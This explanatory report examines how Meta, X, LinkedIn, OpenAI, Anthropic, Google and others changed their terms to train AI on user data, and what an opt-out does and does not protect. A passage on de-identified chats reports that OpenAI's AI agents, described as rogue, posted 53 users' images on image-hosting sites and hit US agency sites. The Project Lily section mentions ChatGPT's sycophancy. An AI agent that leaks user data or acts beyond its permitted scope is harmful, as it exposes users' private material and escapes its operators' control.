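The existing terms therefore still apply. According to Southern's *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (2026), the current advertising terms let Meta crawl advertisers' sites, including for training. A newspaper that only runs a Facebook page has avoided the new clause, but one that also buys adverts to attract subscribers has already accepted the older crawling clause. The CMA's inquiry covers the existing terms as well as the revisions, so it could reach that older clause (CMA, *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta’s commercial terms*, 2026). Its first stage should run until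 January 2027.

A pause is also a weaker concession than a withdrawal, because the company can resume the plan later. In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts, but it went ahead the following year. Manic advises businesses not to expect the same pushback to work twice.

### Why a contract can override a website's wishes

Throughout the dispute, Meta told publishers that they could still use robots.txt, a text file in which a website's owner lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone. A crawler can ignore the file, so its effect depends largely on whether the company that runs the crawler chooses to follow it.

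Owners who want to keep their sites out of AI training have usually had to name each company's crawler separately, and Meta has several. Meta-ExternalAgent, its crawler for AI training, can enter any site whose robots.txt file has no rule for it, so training is allowed by default, much as it is in a chatbot with training switched on. Another crawler supplies Meta's AI search, and a site can block one and allow the other. Kubicki lists two more that may ignore robots.txt, one when a user asks for a particular page and one for security checks.

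On October 30, 2026, OpenAI said in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* that it would honour a shared signal in robots.txt that site owners can use to tell every participating AI provider at once whether they accept training. The signal draws on work at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. OpenAI's existing crawler controls will stay.

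The shared signal should save website owners a lot of work and give them a clearer way to ask, but OpenAI describes it as voluntary, so the AI company still decides whether to comply. OpenAI planned to introduce it only "in the coming months" and expects to adapt its practices as the standards discussions continue. The signal applies to the training of foundational generative models, so owners who object to other uses will still need separate rules.

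A contract can weaken even the request a site makes through robots.txt. Suppose a local newspaper blocks Meta-ExternalAgent in its robots.txt file, but its marketing manager keeps updating its Facebook page after new commercial terms take effect. The newspaper has accepted, by using the page, a contract that authorises Meta to crawl its site. If the newspaper later complains, Meta can cite that contract and say it never agreed to follow the robots.txt file. The newspaper might argue that its specific block should override a general clause, but it would have to persuade a court.

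This worry about Meta's draft was realistic, because neither the commercial terms nor the advertising terms mentioned robots.txt. Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts said owners could use the file "to signal their preferences", but Meta did not publicly promise to follow those preferences. The Norwegian publishers wanted that promise written into the terms. They also asked Meta to use journalism in AI products only under separate, paid agreements, and not to marginalize publishers on its social networks if they refused the new terms.

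### Zoom, Slack and Adobe

Meta's October 16 edit followed a pattern from 2023 and 2024, when three workplace software companies rewrote their terms within days or weeks of an outcry.

| Company | Wording that drew complaints | Wording after the complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom, August 2023 | Zoom could use customers' content for purposes including "machine learning, artificial intelligence, training, testing" | Zoom doesn't train its own or other companies' AI on audio, video, chat, screen sharing or attachments |
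| Slack, May 2024 | Slack's systems analyse messages, content and files to develop AI models | The same analysis, but only for "non-generative" models, such as those that recommend channels and emoji |
| Adobe, June 2024 | Adobe may view customers' content through "both automated and manual methods" | Adobe doesn't train generative AI on customers' content, except work they submit to its Adobe Stock marketplace |

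Zoom, the video-call company, changed course the most. Its broad clause dated from March 2023, but few people noticed it until August. The company first added a promise not to train on calls and chats without the customer's consent. This didn't satisfy critics, because an account's administrator could consent for everyone in a meeting. A few days later, Zoom promised not to train on calls and chats even with consent. It gave up something it had wanted, since it had been asking customers who tried its automatic meeting summaries to let it train on their content.

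Slack, a workplace messaging service, conceded much less. Its privacy principles page seemed to let it train a chatbot on private messages, and a company that objected had to have its administrator email Slack. Slack replied that it used the data for search results and recommendations, and that it didn't train the language models behind its AI assistant on customers' messages. It reworded the page to make this clearer, but it kept using the data for recommendations by default, and customers still had to email Slack to opt out.

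Many customers of Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, took a phrase about automation in its terms to mean AI training, according to Tan's June 2024 New York Times article, *When the terms of service change to make way for AI training*. Adobe said it had never planned this, published two blog posts in response, and added explanations to its terms on June 18. Its general counsel, Dana Rao, said the company had "never trained generative AI on customer content". The exception for Adobe Stock makes that statement less absolute than it sounds, since the photographers who sell pictures there are customers too. Still, the dispute seems to have been mostly about bad drafting, because Adobe's phrase didn't distinguish training from the automatic scanning that companies also do to find illegal material.

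### Why some protests worked

Critics of Zoom, Slack and Adobe had leverage because these companies depend on subscriptions, which customers could cancel. The YouTuber Sasha Yanshin told Tan he had cancelled his Adobe subscription, arguing that a shop that sells a paintbrush doesn't own the painting. Publishers couldn't leave Meta so easily, because many need Facebook and Instagram to reach readers, but they had trade associations and lawyers. The Norwegian association's members account for about 97% of the country's newspaper circulation, so almost the whole industry could act together.

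Early publicity also helped. Nieman Lab published its first report 15 days before Meta's terms were due to start, so the courts could still stop them from taking effect. Zoom's critics objected about four months after its terms took effect, and new wording couldn't have undone any training done by then.

The wording of the terms also mattered, sometimes because it was unclear. Meta's critics could quote a single word, "train", while Adobe's customers objected because they couldn't tell what "automated" meant. Official pressure mattered much more in Meta's case than in the other three. Zoom, Slack and Adobe rewrote their terms within weeks, largely to calm their own customers. Meta edited its draft after a day of bad publicity, but it kept the rest until two courts had ruled against it and the CMA had opened an inquiry.

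Other changes stayed in place despite complaints. Google changed eight words of its privacy policy in July 2023 to cover training its chatbot and other services on public information. Anthropic went ahead with training on Claude users' chats despite criticism of its consent screen, and Atlassian kept its default for customers on cheaper plans. GitHub's change is the hardest to explain by money or publicity alone, because many of the programmers it affected were paying customers and GitHub announced its plan clearly a month in advance.

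GitHub and Anthropic let each user opt out of training, while Meta's business customers could refuse only by leaving. An opt-out probably weakens protest considerably, because the people who care most can protect themselves in a minute and have less reason to keep campaigning. The data of people who never heard about the change is still used for training. If Meta reintroduced its terms with an opt-out for publishers, it might meet far less resistance while still collecting content from most of the small businesses that use its products.

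## Have new terms reached data people had already shared?

Meta, X and LinkedIn have all trained AI on their users' posts, including posts written before anyone was training chatbots on them. The people who wrote those older posts couldn't have taken AI training into account. Many of them got a chance to refuse only years later, and some never got one.

### The US rule

In 2004 the FTC brought its first case over a change to a privacy policy, against Gateway Learning, which sold children's reading lessons under the name "Hooked on Phonics". The company's website promised not to sell, rent or loan customers' personal information without their explicit consent. According to the FTC, the company began renting that information to marketers in April 2003, including children's age ranges and gender. In June it rewrote the policy to allow this without telling existing customers, and until July 1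 it kept renting out information they had provided under the old policy.

The FTC charged Gateway with deception for breaking its promises about sharing information and announcing changes. It also argued that applying the new policy to old information was unfair, a separate legal ground with its own test. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004), the practice met that test because it had caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. The injury was unwanted mail and sales calls.

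Gateway settled without admitting it had broken the law, and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. Howard Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." The FTC's order, *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004), allowed the company to apply material policy changes to information it had already collected only if the customer opted in.

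The order bound only Gateway and was due to end in September 2024. Because the company settled, no court ruled on the FTC's argument. In 2023 the agency made a similar allegation against a genetic testing company that had widened the range of businesses it could share customers' data with. The change also covered data the company already held.

In a February 2024 warning about quiet changes to terms, the FTC applied the same reasoning to AI training. It argued that a business can't collect data under one set of privacy commitments and then "unilaterally renege" on them. But the warning was mainly about surreptitious changes. It doesn't settle whether a company that wants to train on users' old photos can email every user a clear explanation and offer an opt-out, or whether it needs an opt-in, as the Gateway order would have required.

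### Does the FTC's warning still stand?

The warning was a staff blog post, so it never had the force of a rule. It was still on the FTC's website in May 2026, although Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* reports that the agency removed other posts about AI in 2025. Privacy Security Academy, a training organisation, says in *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026) that the current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has pulled back much of the guidance his predecessor issued through the agency's business blog.

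The law behind the warning hasn't changed, but the FTC's priorities have. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes how the agency has cut back on cases about what AI tools can do while still pursuing companies that deceive their customers. None of the recent cases it reviews involved a retroactive change to a privacy policy. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy on AI companies that steer their systems' answers towards undisclosed goals. It warned them not to bury the disclosure in their terms of service, which suggests that it still objects to companies relying on fine print.

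Ferguson has also told Congress that the law the FTC relies on for privacy cases is "not the ideally suited tool" for the modern data economy, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026). A company that broke an explicit promise not to train on users' data would probably still risk an FTC case, but a case based only on unfairness looks less likely than it did in 2024.

Even a more active FTC might struggle to bring such a case against a social network. Gateway had made an explicit promise, whereas social networks' terms have long given them broad permission to use what people post. The harm is also harder to identify, because someone whose old photos helped train an image model may never notice any effect, while Gateway's customers got sales calls.

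### Purpose limitation in the EU

In Europe, the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation requires a company to specify why it is collecting personal data, and bars it from later using the data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. The company must also tell people before using their data for a new purpose.

Whether two purposes are compatible depends on factors such as how closely they are linked, the circumstances in which the company collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use might affect people, and what safeguards the company has added. Consent can permit a new use even if the purposes are incompatible.

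Suppose a nurse listed a career history on LinkedIn in 2011 to find work. Recommending jobs to the nurse is clearly compatible with that purpose. Training a model to write other people's messages is much further from it, though LinkedIn could point out that the profile was public and that the company filters out sensitive details. The GDPR still applies to a public profile, but people's expectations about who will see it affect whether a new use counts as compatible.

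A company also needs a legal basis for the new use. Meta relied on legitimate interests, which gives people a right to object. European law can therefore permit training on old posts, but it requires companies to give people notice and a way to refuse. The US has no equivalent general federal law.

### Meta's plan for public posts

According to the *DPC statement on Meta AI*, Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) in March 2024 that it planned to train its language model on public content that adults had shared on Facebook and Instagram across the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area. The DPC is the main privacy regulator for many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Meta's plan covered old posts as well as new ones, so an adult who had posted publicly for 15 years could have all of those posts in the training set.

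Meta notified European users in May and planned to begin in late June. Tan reports that the European Center for Digital Rights, a campaign group, filed complaints in 11 countries. The DPC also raised concerns, and Meta paused the plan in June. In September the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, for an opinion on how data protection law applies to AI training.

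Meta revised its plan after the board issued its opinion and started training in late May 2025, using much the same posts it had wanted a year earlier. The Law Society of Ireland's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* describes clearer notices and easier-to-use objection forms. These changes helped people who still used their accounts, but someone who had abandoned a public profile years earlier could easily have missed the notices.

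A German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction to stop the restart, but the court refused a few days before Meta began. In a preliminary assessment, the judges found that Meta had a legitimate interest in training its models and no equally effective way to do so that was less intrusive for users. They accepted that the data might include sensitive information and details about people other than the account holder, but decided that Meta's interest outweighed the users'.

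The court relied partly on the posts being public, since search engines could already find many of them. It also considered that Meta removed direct identifiers, such as names and email addresses, and that users could object or make their posts private. The association also argued that Meta was combining data from separate services in breach of the EU's Digital Markets Act. The judges disagreed because Meta wasn't linking information about particular individuals.

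The point about public posts is weaker for old ones. Someone who posted publicly in 2010 accepted that strangers might read the post, but had little reason to expect a company to use it to build a commercial text generator. The ability to object is a better argument because it gives people a say before training starts, but only if they receive the notice.

Brazil's data protection authority suspended Meta's use of personal data for AI training in July 2024, citing an inadequate legal basis, unclear information, obstacles to opting out and risks to children. It lifted the suspension at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify its objection form and temporarily exclude data from under-18s. As in Europe, Meta kept access to adults' existing public posts but had to make opting out easier, though the process took less time in Brazil.

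Meta didn't delay training on Americans' posts as it had with Europeans', and Tan reports that it could train on public posts in the US without the kind of alert it sent to Europeans. In September 2023, Meta announced that its new language model was trained on user data that the previous version hadn't included. By the time Europeans were filling in objection forms in 2025, Meta had been training on Americans' posts for well over a year.

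### X and Grok

X gave its users much less warning. It had added a sentence about machine learning and AI to its privacy policy in September 2023. On May 7, 2024, it began processing Europeans' public posts to train Grok. It introduced a setting to refuse this ten weeks later, on July 16, according to the Swiss data protection commissioner's *Conclusion of preliminary investigation X formerly Twitter* (2025). The setting allowed training by default, so anyone who objected had to switch it off, as Silicon Republic's *DPC says X has paused processing EU user data after court order* (2024) explains.

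In August 2024 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) made an urgent application to the Irish High Court. No lead regulator under the GDPR had taken such action before, according to the DPC's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had processed between May 7 and August 1. The DPC describes this as an agreement X made while the application was before the judge, although Silicon Republic's headline mentions a court order.

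Those dates refer to when X processed the posts, so a post processed that summer could be covered even if it was written in 2015. The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024) reports that X made its undertaking permanent on September 4, which ended the case.

In remarks that the Data Protection Commission (2024) published, the judge, Ms Justice Reynolds, said X had introduced safeguards months after the processing began and hadn't given them to all users immediately. She also understood that X was already using the data to train an early version of Grok. The undertaking dealt with that batch of data but didn't prohibit X from training on Europeans' posts in general.

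The Swiss commissioner closed his preliminary investigation into X in March 2025, finding that its opt-out setting met the requirements of Swiss law. He added that users shared responsibility for using the controls available to them. That is reasonable for people who know about the setting, but it doesn't cover the ten weeks before the setting existed.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2025) reopened the question the following month with an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and whether it had been open about doing so. The inquiry appears in the timeline of the DPC's annual report for 2025, published on June 30, 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). The DPC doesn't appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026, more than 19 months after the inquiry began.

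Tech.co told readers that they couldn't opt out of the training clause in X's November 2024 terms. That is true of the contract, but users can refuse training in practice through the setting the Swiss commissioner described. X could withdraw that setting and still have permission under the contract to train on their data.

In the US, X asked the FTC on May 15, 2026, to cancel or modify a 2022 privacy order that requires it to report regularly to the agency (Budington, 2026, *X's FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected*). X argues that the order blocks its work on AI. But Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026) points out that Grok still trains on US users' posts by default, so the order evidently hasn't prevented this training. The FTC opened the request to public comment on June 3.

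### Old messages and new AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, can also expose old data. Suppose someone emailed a friend about a divorce in 2019, and the friend connects an agent to the inbox in 2026. The agent may read the email while looking for something else. If the agent's provider trains on what it reads, the email could enter a training set, and the person who wrote it would have no account setting to prevent this.

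The DPC has begun to object to this. In November 2026, at the regulator's request, X suspended AI training on information about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* attributes the news to POLITICO. X had already trained on this information, whereas many of the regulators' earlier challenges were to plans for training.

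On December 4, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that several companies had committed not to carry out plans to train on data that agents or similar tools extracted from private messages (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, 2026). The DPC called such training a serious intrusion that doesn't comply with the GDPR. It didn't name the companies. Because it supervises them only for the EU and EEA, people elsewhere can't assume that the commitments cover their messages.

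The DPC wanted training on private messages dropped altogether, a firmer position than it took on Meta's public posts, where it accepted better notices and an objection form. The difference is probably because one person's opt-out can't protect the other people in a conversation.

### LinkedIn

In September 2024, 404 Media reported that LinkedIn had started training generative AI on members' data before updating its terms to cover this. Members could opt out by switching off a setting that was on by default. LinkedIn said this would stop future training but wouldn't affect training that had already taken place. It initially excluded members in the EU and some other places with similar laws from the training.

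LinkedIn members in the US could opt out, but many learned this only after LinkedIn had begun training AI on their data. LinkedIn disclosed the practice in a later policy change, so someone who compared the old and new terms would have dated its start too late.

In November 2025, LinkedIn extended AI training to data from members in Europe and elsewhere, including their existing profiles and public posts. It told members in advance. LinkedIn launched in 2003, so some members had been adding to their profiles for more than two decades.

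Regulators also changed LinkedIn's plan before it started. Owen and Verbraeken explain in *LinkedIn will limit the volume and nature of user data* that the Dutch authority raised concerns and the DPC then intervened as lead regulator. LinkedIn reduced the amount of personal data it would use, excluded members under 18 and added filters for sensitive information, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI training* (2025). These changes matter more than a clearer notice because they also protect people who never open their settings.

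The Data Protection Commission required LinkedIn to report within five months on how well its safeguards were working. It also expected LinkedIn to tell members they had a right to object, which they could do with a switch in their account settings, according to the commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training*. Europeans got much the same kind of switch as Americans, but they had it before training on their data began.

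### Where people could refuse

The table compares the EU and the US, where the differences are clearest.

| Platform | Existing data used | Refusal in the EU | Refusal in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Adults' public posts and other public content | Objection form, available before training began in 2025 | No comparable objection form |
| X | Public posts | Setting added ten weeks after processing began; X later gave up that batch of data | Setting, with training on by default |
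| LinkedIn | Profiles and public posts | Setting, with notice before training began in 2025 | Setting, but training began before the terms mentioned it |

Location mattered most at Meta. In 2025, a Facebook user in Dublin could object and keep public posts from 2012 out of Meta's training. A user in Boston could delete such posts or make them private, but had no form for keeping them public and refusing training.

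The regional difference remained in October 2026, during the dispute over Meta's business terms. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, tested Meta's privacy pages from a US account. The pages showed an option to object to the use of personal information for Meta AI when the connection was routed through London, but not when it came from a US location. Even with the London connection, the form returned an error message limiting it to "people in certain regions". Cole also found two people in the UK and EU who had posted instructions on Instagram and said Meta had approved their objections.

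Meta relied on legitimate interests rather than consent, so it still used the posts of Europeans who did nothing. Cole's article therefore goes too far in attributing the European option to a GDPR requirement for explicit consent.

X and LinkedIn users in both Europe and the US could eventually refuse to have their data used for training, and location mainly affected timing and oversight. LinkedIn waited over a year longer to train on Europeans' data than on US users' data, and X had to give up a batch of European posts after the DPC went to court. US users had the same kind of switch, but no regulator reviewed the companies' plans beforehand.

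### Rules that apply only to new data

Companies can avoid most of this problem by training only on data they collect after the terms change, because people then know the terms before they decide what to type or upload. Anthropic limited its 2025 change to new and resumed chats, and Google's August 2025 announcement about Gemini referred to future uploads.

A social network could do the same fairly easily, since every post has a date. It could train only on posts written after it notified users, or ask users to opt in their earlier posts, as the Gateway order required for old information. Meta, X and LinkedIn didn't, probably because their archives are valuable. A network that started from zero would need years to build a comparable collection, while competitors might already have copied many of its older public posts from the web.

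That argument has some force for posts that anyone can read without an account, but it is weaker for material that outsiders can't easily collect, such as a full LinkedIn profile that only signed-in users can see. A cut-off date can also be hard to apply. A profile edited today may still contain a career history written in 2011, and a company would have to decide whether the edit makes the whole page new.

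For users, it matters most whether they refuse before training starts, because refusing later or deleting a post doesn't change models that are already trained. The DPC's two announcements about X's undertaking in 2024 don't mention destroying any version of Grok, even though the judge believed X had used the disputed posts to train one. Refusing late is still worthwhile, because companies regularly train new models and could otherwise use the same posts again.

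## What keeps happening to your data after you opt out?

Even when users opt out of training before typing anything, the provider can still use what they write in several ways. Some depend on what the user does later, such as rating a reply, and others on decisions the user never sees.

### Rating a reply

Rating an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down gives the provider much more than a comment on that answer, even after you opt out. OpenAI warns about this on its data controls page, but only in the answer to the last question.

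The table compares the rules at three companies. The Google row applies to people who have turned Keep Activity off.

| Company | What feedback releases | Data from connected apps | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The entire conversation | Not specified | Not specified |
| Anthropic | The entire conversation | Excluded, unless the user copied it into the chat | Up to 5 years |
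| Google | The feedback and the last 24 hours of chats | Included | Up to 3 years |

Google wrote its rule before it separated chat history from training in November 2026, so the details may have changed. As written, the rule could cover more than one conversation. If someone with Keep Activity off uploads a letter from the bank in the morning and reports a bad recipe in the afternoon, Google may collect the letter along with the complaint, and its review teams may read both.

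Anthropic removes the user's ID from feedback and promises not to combine it with the user's other conversations. Besides training on the feedback, the company may use it for research and to "study user behavior".

Developers need to see what the user disliked to make use of a thumbs-down, but they don't need a bank letter from elsewhere in the conversation to understand a complaint about a recipe. For users who have opted out, a provider could record only the vote, or ask permission before collecting the rest of the conversation.

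### Chats flagged for safety

Users can avoid the feedback exception by never pressing the feedback buttons, but they have much less control over whether an automated system flags a conversation as a possible rule violation. A crime novelist who asks Claude how a poisoner might escape detection could trigger a flag without doing anything wrong. Anthropic indirectly acknowledged this problem in 2025, when it said that one reason it wanted to use ordinary chats was to flag fewer harmless conversations.

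Anthropic's terms allow it to train on flagged chats for safety research, but some of its help pages, including *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, mention only detecting violations and enforcing its rules. An excerpt of the privacy policy archived by ConductAtlas describes the use of flagged chats as "model improvement". A separate Anthropic notice lists flagged material as a source of training data, along with feedback and chats from users who agreed to training.

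It is therefore unclear whether a flagged chat can help train Claude itself or only the models that detect misuse. The difference matters to the novelist, who has opted out of training Claude but might not mind improving misuse detection.

Google's position is also unclear. With Keep Activity off, Google still uses chats to protect itself, its users and the public, with help from human reviewers. When it explains its legal grounds to Europeans, it gives "updating safety classifiers and model filters" as an example of protecting people from harm. A classifier is a model that sorts content into categories, so updating one could mean training it on chats. In the same document, Google says it doesn't use these chats to improve its AI models unless the user sends feedback. Both statements could be true if Google updates its classifiers with other data, or if it doesn't count classifiers among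 those AI models.

OpenAI's clearest safety exception covers sessions in its Daybreak programme. Another applies to its memory settings. OpenAI says it may still use "limited, safety-relevant context" in rare, high-risk situations, even for people who have turned off memory or personalisation.

### Old chats and copies without a name

OpenAI's opt-out promise covers only new conversations, so the company could still use earlier chats in later training runs while they remain in the account. Archiving a chat makes no difference, because it only moves the chat out of the main list. Someone who opts out after two years of using ChatGPT should probably delete their old conversations too.

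Providers may keep some chats even after the user deletes them. OpenAI's 30-day deletion limit doesn't apply to chats it has already de-identified and separated from the account. If human reviewers have seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, along with related data such as the user's language, device type and location, even if the user deletes the activity.

Google says these copies are no longer connected to the user's account. This makes it harder for a reviewer to learn who wrote a chat, but it also means the writer can't delete the copy.

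The same problem came up in September 2026, when *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode* (Mills, 2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure that its AI agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. OpenAI said the images came from people who hadn't opted out of training, but *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company can't link them to accounts. OpenAI therefore presumably relied on its rules for selecting training data rather than checking each person's setting.

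According to Constantin, OpenAI prepares chats for training by removing the account details and then using a version of a program called Privacy Filter to strip out names, contact details and account numbers. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that personal details may remain in the data afterward.

Suppose a midwife writes, "I'm the only midwife on the island, and Dr Harris was drunk at a birth last Tuesday." A filter that works perfectly would remove "Harris", but anyone who lives on the island could still identify both people, and deleting any other single word wouldn't prevent that. Removing every detail of this kind would leave very little for a model to learn from, so a developer that trains on real conversations has to accept some risk that people will be identified.

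Google's settings also don't control whether it anonymises chats and uses them to improve its services. Most users would have little to worry about if nobody could trace the anonymised data to a person, so their privacy depends on how thoroughly Google anonymises it. A chat like the midwife's is difficult to anonymise without discarding most of it.

### Who reads ChatGPT conversations?

On September 14, 2026, the news site 404 Media published *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, in which Cox (2026) reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read users' chats and to rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies. Cox had seen leaked internal documents and some of the users' prompts. The project has since led to a lawsuit.

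The documents show contractors training ChatGPT not to present itself as human and to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter users or agree with them. Reviewers may see entire conversations, which makes sense for this work because sycophancy can build up slowly. If ChatGPT calls a business plan "promising", a reviewer can't tell whether that is flattery without reading the plan, and perhaps the ten messages in which the user pushed for a kinder verdict. Seeing more of the conversation helps reviewers judge the response, but it also exposes more of the user's life to them.

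Contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information before prompts reach them, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. A person who works with the prompts told 404 Media that users probably wouldn't imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations.

OpenAI was already warning users in early 2023 that its trainers might read their ChatGPT conversations, and on its current help page it asks people not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want reviewed. The new information was the scale of the human review and the kind of material that reached the contractors. The warning on the help page does little for people who never open it, and many people use ChatGPT for the conversations OpenAI advises against, such as those they might otherwise have with a therapist.

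Opted-out chats should not be part of Project Lily. OpenAI gives four reasons why authorised employees and contractors may access users' content. The one that fits the project, improving model performance, applies "unless you have opted out". The feedback exception probably still applies. If someone who has opted out presses thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on that conversation, and a contractor could presumably read it. A chat from before the opt-out could also be included if OpenAI had already separated it from the account.

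This answer relies on OpenAI's own account of its rules. Leaked prompts can show that contractors read real conversations, but if a prompt has no username, readers can't tell which settings the user had chosen.

Opting out removes what is probably the most common reason for a stranger to read a chat, but OpenAI's staff and contractors may still open one to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or fix a problem with the product, or to handle legal matters. The company says it limits access to people who need it, logs every instance and requires privacy training.

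Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. If it follows its published rules, the reviewers should see chats only from users who have allowed training, apart from feedback and flagged conversations.

### Court orders

A court can override a provider's ordinary deletion rules. In 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats that users had deleted. In one version of its help page about training, OpenAI warned that retention for certain services "may be affected by recent legal developments".

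Opting out of training did not protect people from this court order, because the order concerned storage. Someone could have refused training and deleted every conversation, which is about as much as ChatGPT's settings allow, and OpenAI could still have had copies. OpenAI promises to delete chats within 30 days, except those it must keep for "security or legal reasons", so another court could order it to keep chats in a different case.

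Businesses with zero data retention are in a better position because the provider has no stored conversations to preserve. The closest option for ChatGPT consumers is a temporary chat, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days, during which a court order could still cover it.

### Did ChatGPT's training setting switch itself back on?

All of these exceptions apply even when the opt-out itself works. In September 2026, some ChatGPT users said theirs hadn't. The AI Downside describes a discussion on September 9 and 10 on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The user who started it said they had turned training off, "made a careful note of when I did it", and later found it on again. Another said they had turned the setting off the previous week and found it on that morning. A third reported noticing the change after resubscribing and updating the app.

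Several other users, notably in the EU, wrote that their setting had stayed off for months or even years. An OpenAI employee replied that the company works hard to protect users' privacy and does more than the law requires, but didn't explain the reports of settings changing.

Nobody has established what caused these reports or how many people were affected. The AI Downside found no evidence that OpenAI was deliberately turning the setting on, and suggests that some app updates, account changes or lapsed subscriptions may reset it.

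Some of the reports may have simpler explanations. The setting is supposed to apply across a signed-in user's whole account, on the web and on phones. A signed-out user's choice stays in one browser, so someone who opens ChatGPT in another browser without signing in would presumably see the setting switched on. People could also confuse two accounts or misremember changing the setting. None of these explains the report from the user who resubscribed very well. A fault in how OpenAI carries settings from one plan to another would fit better, but a single comment is weak evidence.

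The users whose setting stayed off don't disprove the complaints. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, according to Cox. If a fault affected one in 10,000 of them, about 90,000 people would find their setting reversed, while the rest would see no change. But people who find the setting back on have more reason to comment than people who don't, so a forum thread with a few dozen complaints could also come from a much rarer fault, or from several unrelated mistakes.

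The regional pattern could mean that OpenAI handles European accounts more carefully because of the GDPR, but with only a handful of comments from Europeans, it could also be chance.

If a user's training opt-out was reversed, OpenAI could train on whatever they wrote until they noticed. Opting out again would protect only new conversations. To protect chats from the affected period, the user would have to delete them, and might not know when that period began.

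OpenAI could settle most of this by showing each user a dated history of changes to the setting, which it presumably already records in some form. Until then, people who want evidence of their choice can file a request through the privacy portal, since OpenAI has confirmed those requests by email. A portal request might also protect someone whose setting later changed, but OpenAI would need to confirm that the request still applies when the setting allows training.

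### What can outsiders check?

Users can see whether the training switch is off today, and they can request a copy of their data from OpenAI. The copy should include the conversations stored in their account, but probably not chats that OpenAI has separated from the account, because the company would have no easy way to know whose they were. It also wouldn't show whether a conversation had been used in a training run.

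Testing the model is more promising, but slow. A researcher could open two accounts, leave training on in one and turn it off in the other, and describe dozens of invented things in each, such as a cheese from a village that doesn't exist, using names that appear nowhere else. Once the company had released new models, the researcher would ask them about the invented things from a new account, so that the chatbot couldn't look up the old conversations in its memory.

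If a model could describe a cheese that the researcher had mentioned only in the opted-out account, that would be strong evidence that the company had trained on that account's chats. If the model recognised none of the names, that would be almost no evidence either way, because the company may train on only a small share of its chats, its filters may remove odd names, and a single mention among an enormous number of examples usually has too little effect on a model to detect. A negative result is useful only if the model recognises many names from the account with training on and none from the opted-out one.

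Even then, the test would miss some kinds of use. A contractor might read an opted-out conversation and give one reply a low score for flattery. The developer could use that score to adjust the model without the model learning the name of the cheese.

People inside the company have better evidence, but de-identification also limits what they can check. Anthropic promises to leave a user's earlier chats out of future training after an opt-out, and it separates chats from the user's ID before using them. To do both, it must either keep a way to find a person's chats after the separation or wait until shortly before training to separate them. Anthropic tells users that they "maintain full control", but in the same article it describes their rights over personal data as limited and requests about its training dataset as complex.

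An auditor would therefore need to test the system before that separation happens. The auditor could, for example, pick a random sample of accounts that had opted out by a certain date, follow their later conversations through the company's systems, and count how many were selected for training. The auditor could then set aside those with feedback or a safety flag and ask the company to explain the rest. The same sample would show whether any settings had changed without the user's involvement, which would help resolve the September complaints.

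Outsiders can't check whether a company honours opt-outs, because that requires access to account settings, stored chats and training data at the same time. They have mostly relied on leaks and on what companies choose to disclose. These can expose problems, as when documents about Project Lily showed how much contractors were reading, but a lack of leaks is weak evidence that a company has honoured every opt-out.

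## Does an opt-out count as meaningful consent?

For most users, an opt-out probably doesn't count as meaningful consent. Someone who finds the training switch, understands it and leaves it on has agreed to training. But the provider can't tell that person apart from someone who has never opened the settings, and the best available survey suggests that few users know they have a choice. In Europe, companies mostly rely on a legal basis that doesn't require consent, so the opt-out serves a different purpose there.

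### What consent requires

Consent makes it acceptable to do something that would otherwise wrong a person. A surgeon who operates without a patient's agreement may be committing an assault, even if the operation goes well. In ethics, agreement usually has this effect only if the person understands what they are agreeing to, isn't under pressure and means to give permission.

Silence can sometimes count as agreement, which philosophers call tacit consent. Suppose a choir leader says she will record tonight's rehearsal unless anyone objects, then waits, and nobody speaks. She can fairly treat this as agreement because everyone heard her, objecting would have been easy, and the singers knew how she would interpret their silence. If she had put the same announcement on page six of last year's membership form, she could infer almost nothing from their silence. An opt-out can therefore count as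 consent in the ethical sense, but only if users know about it.

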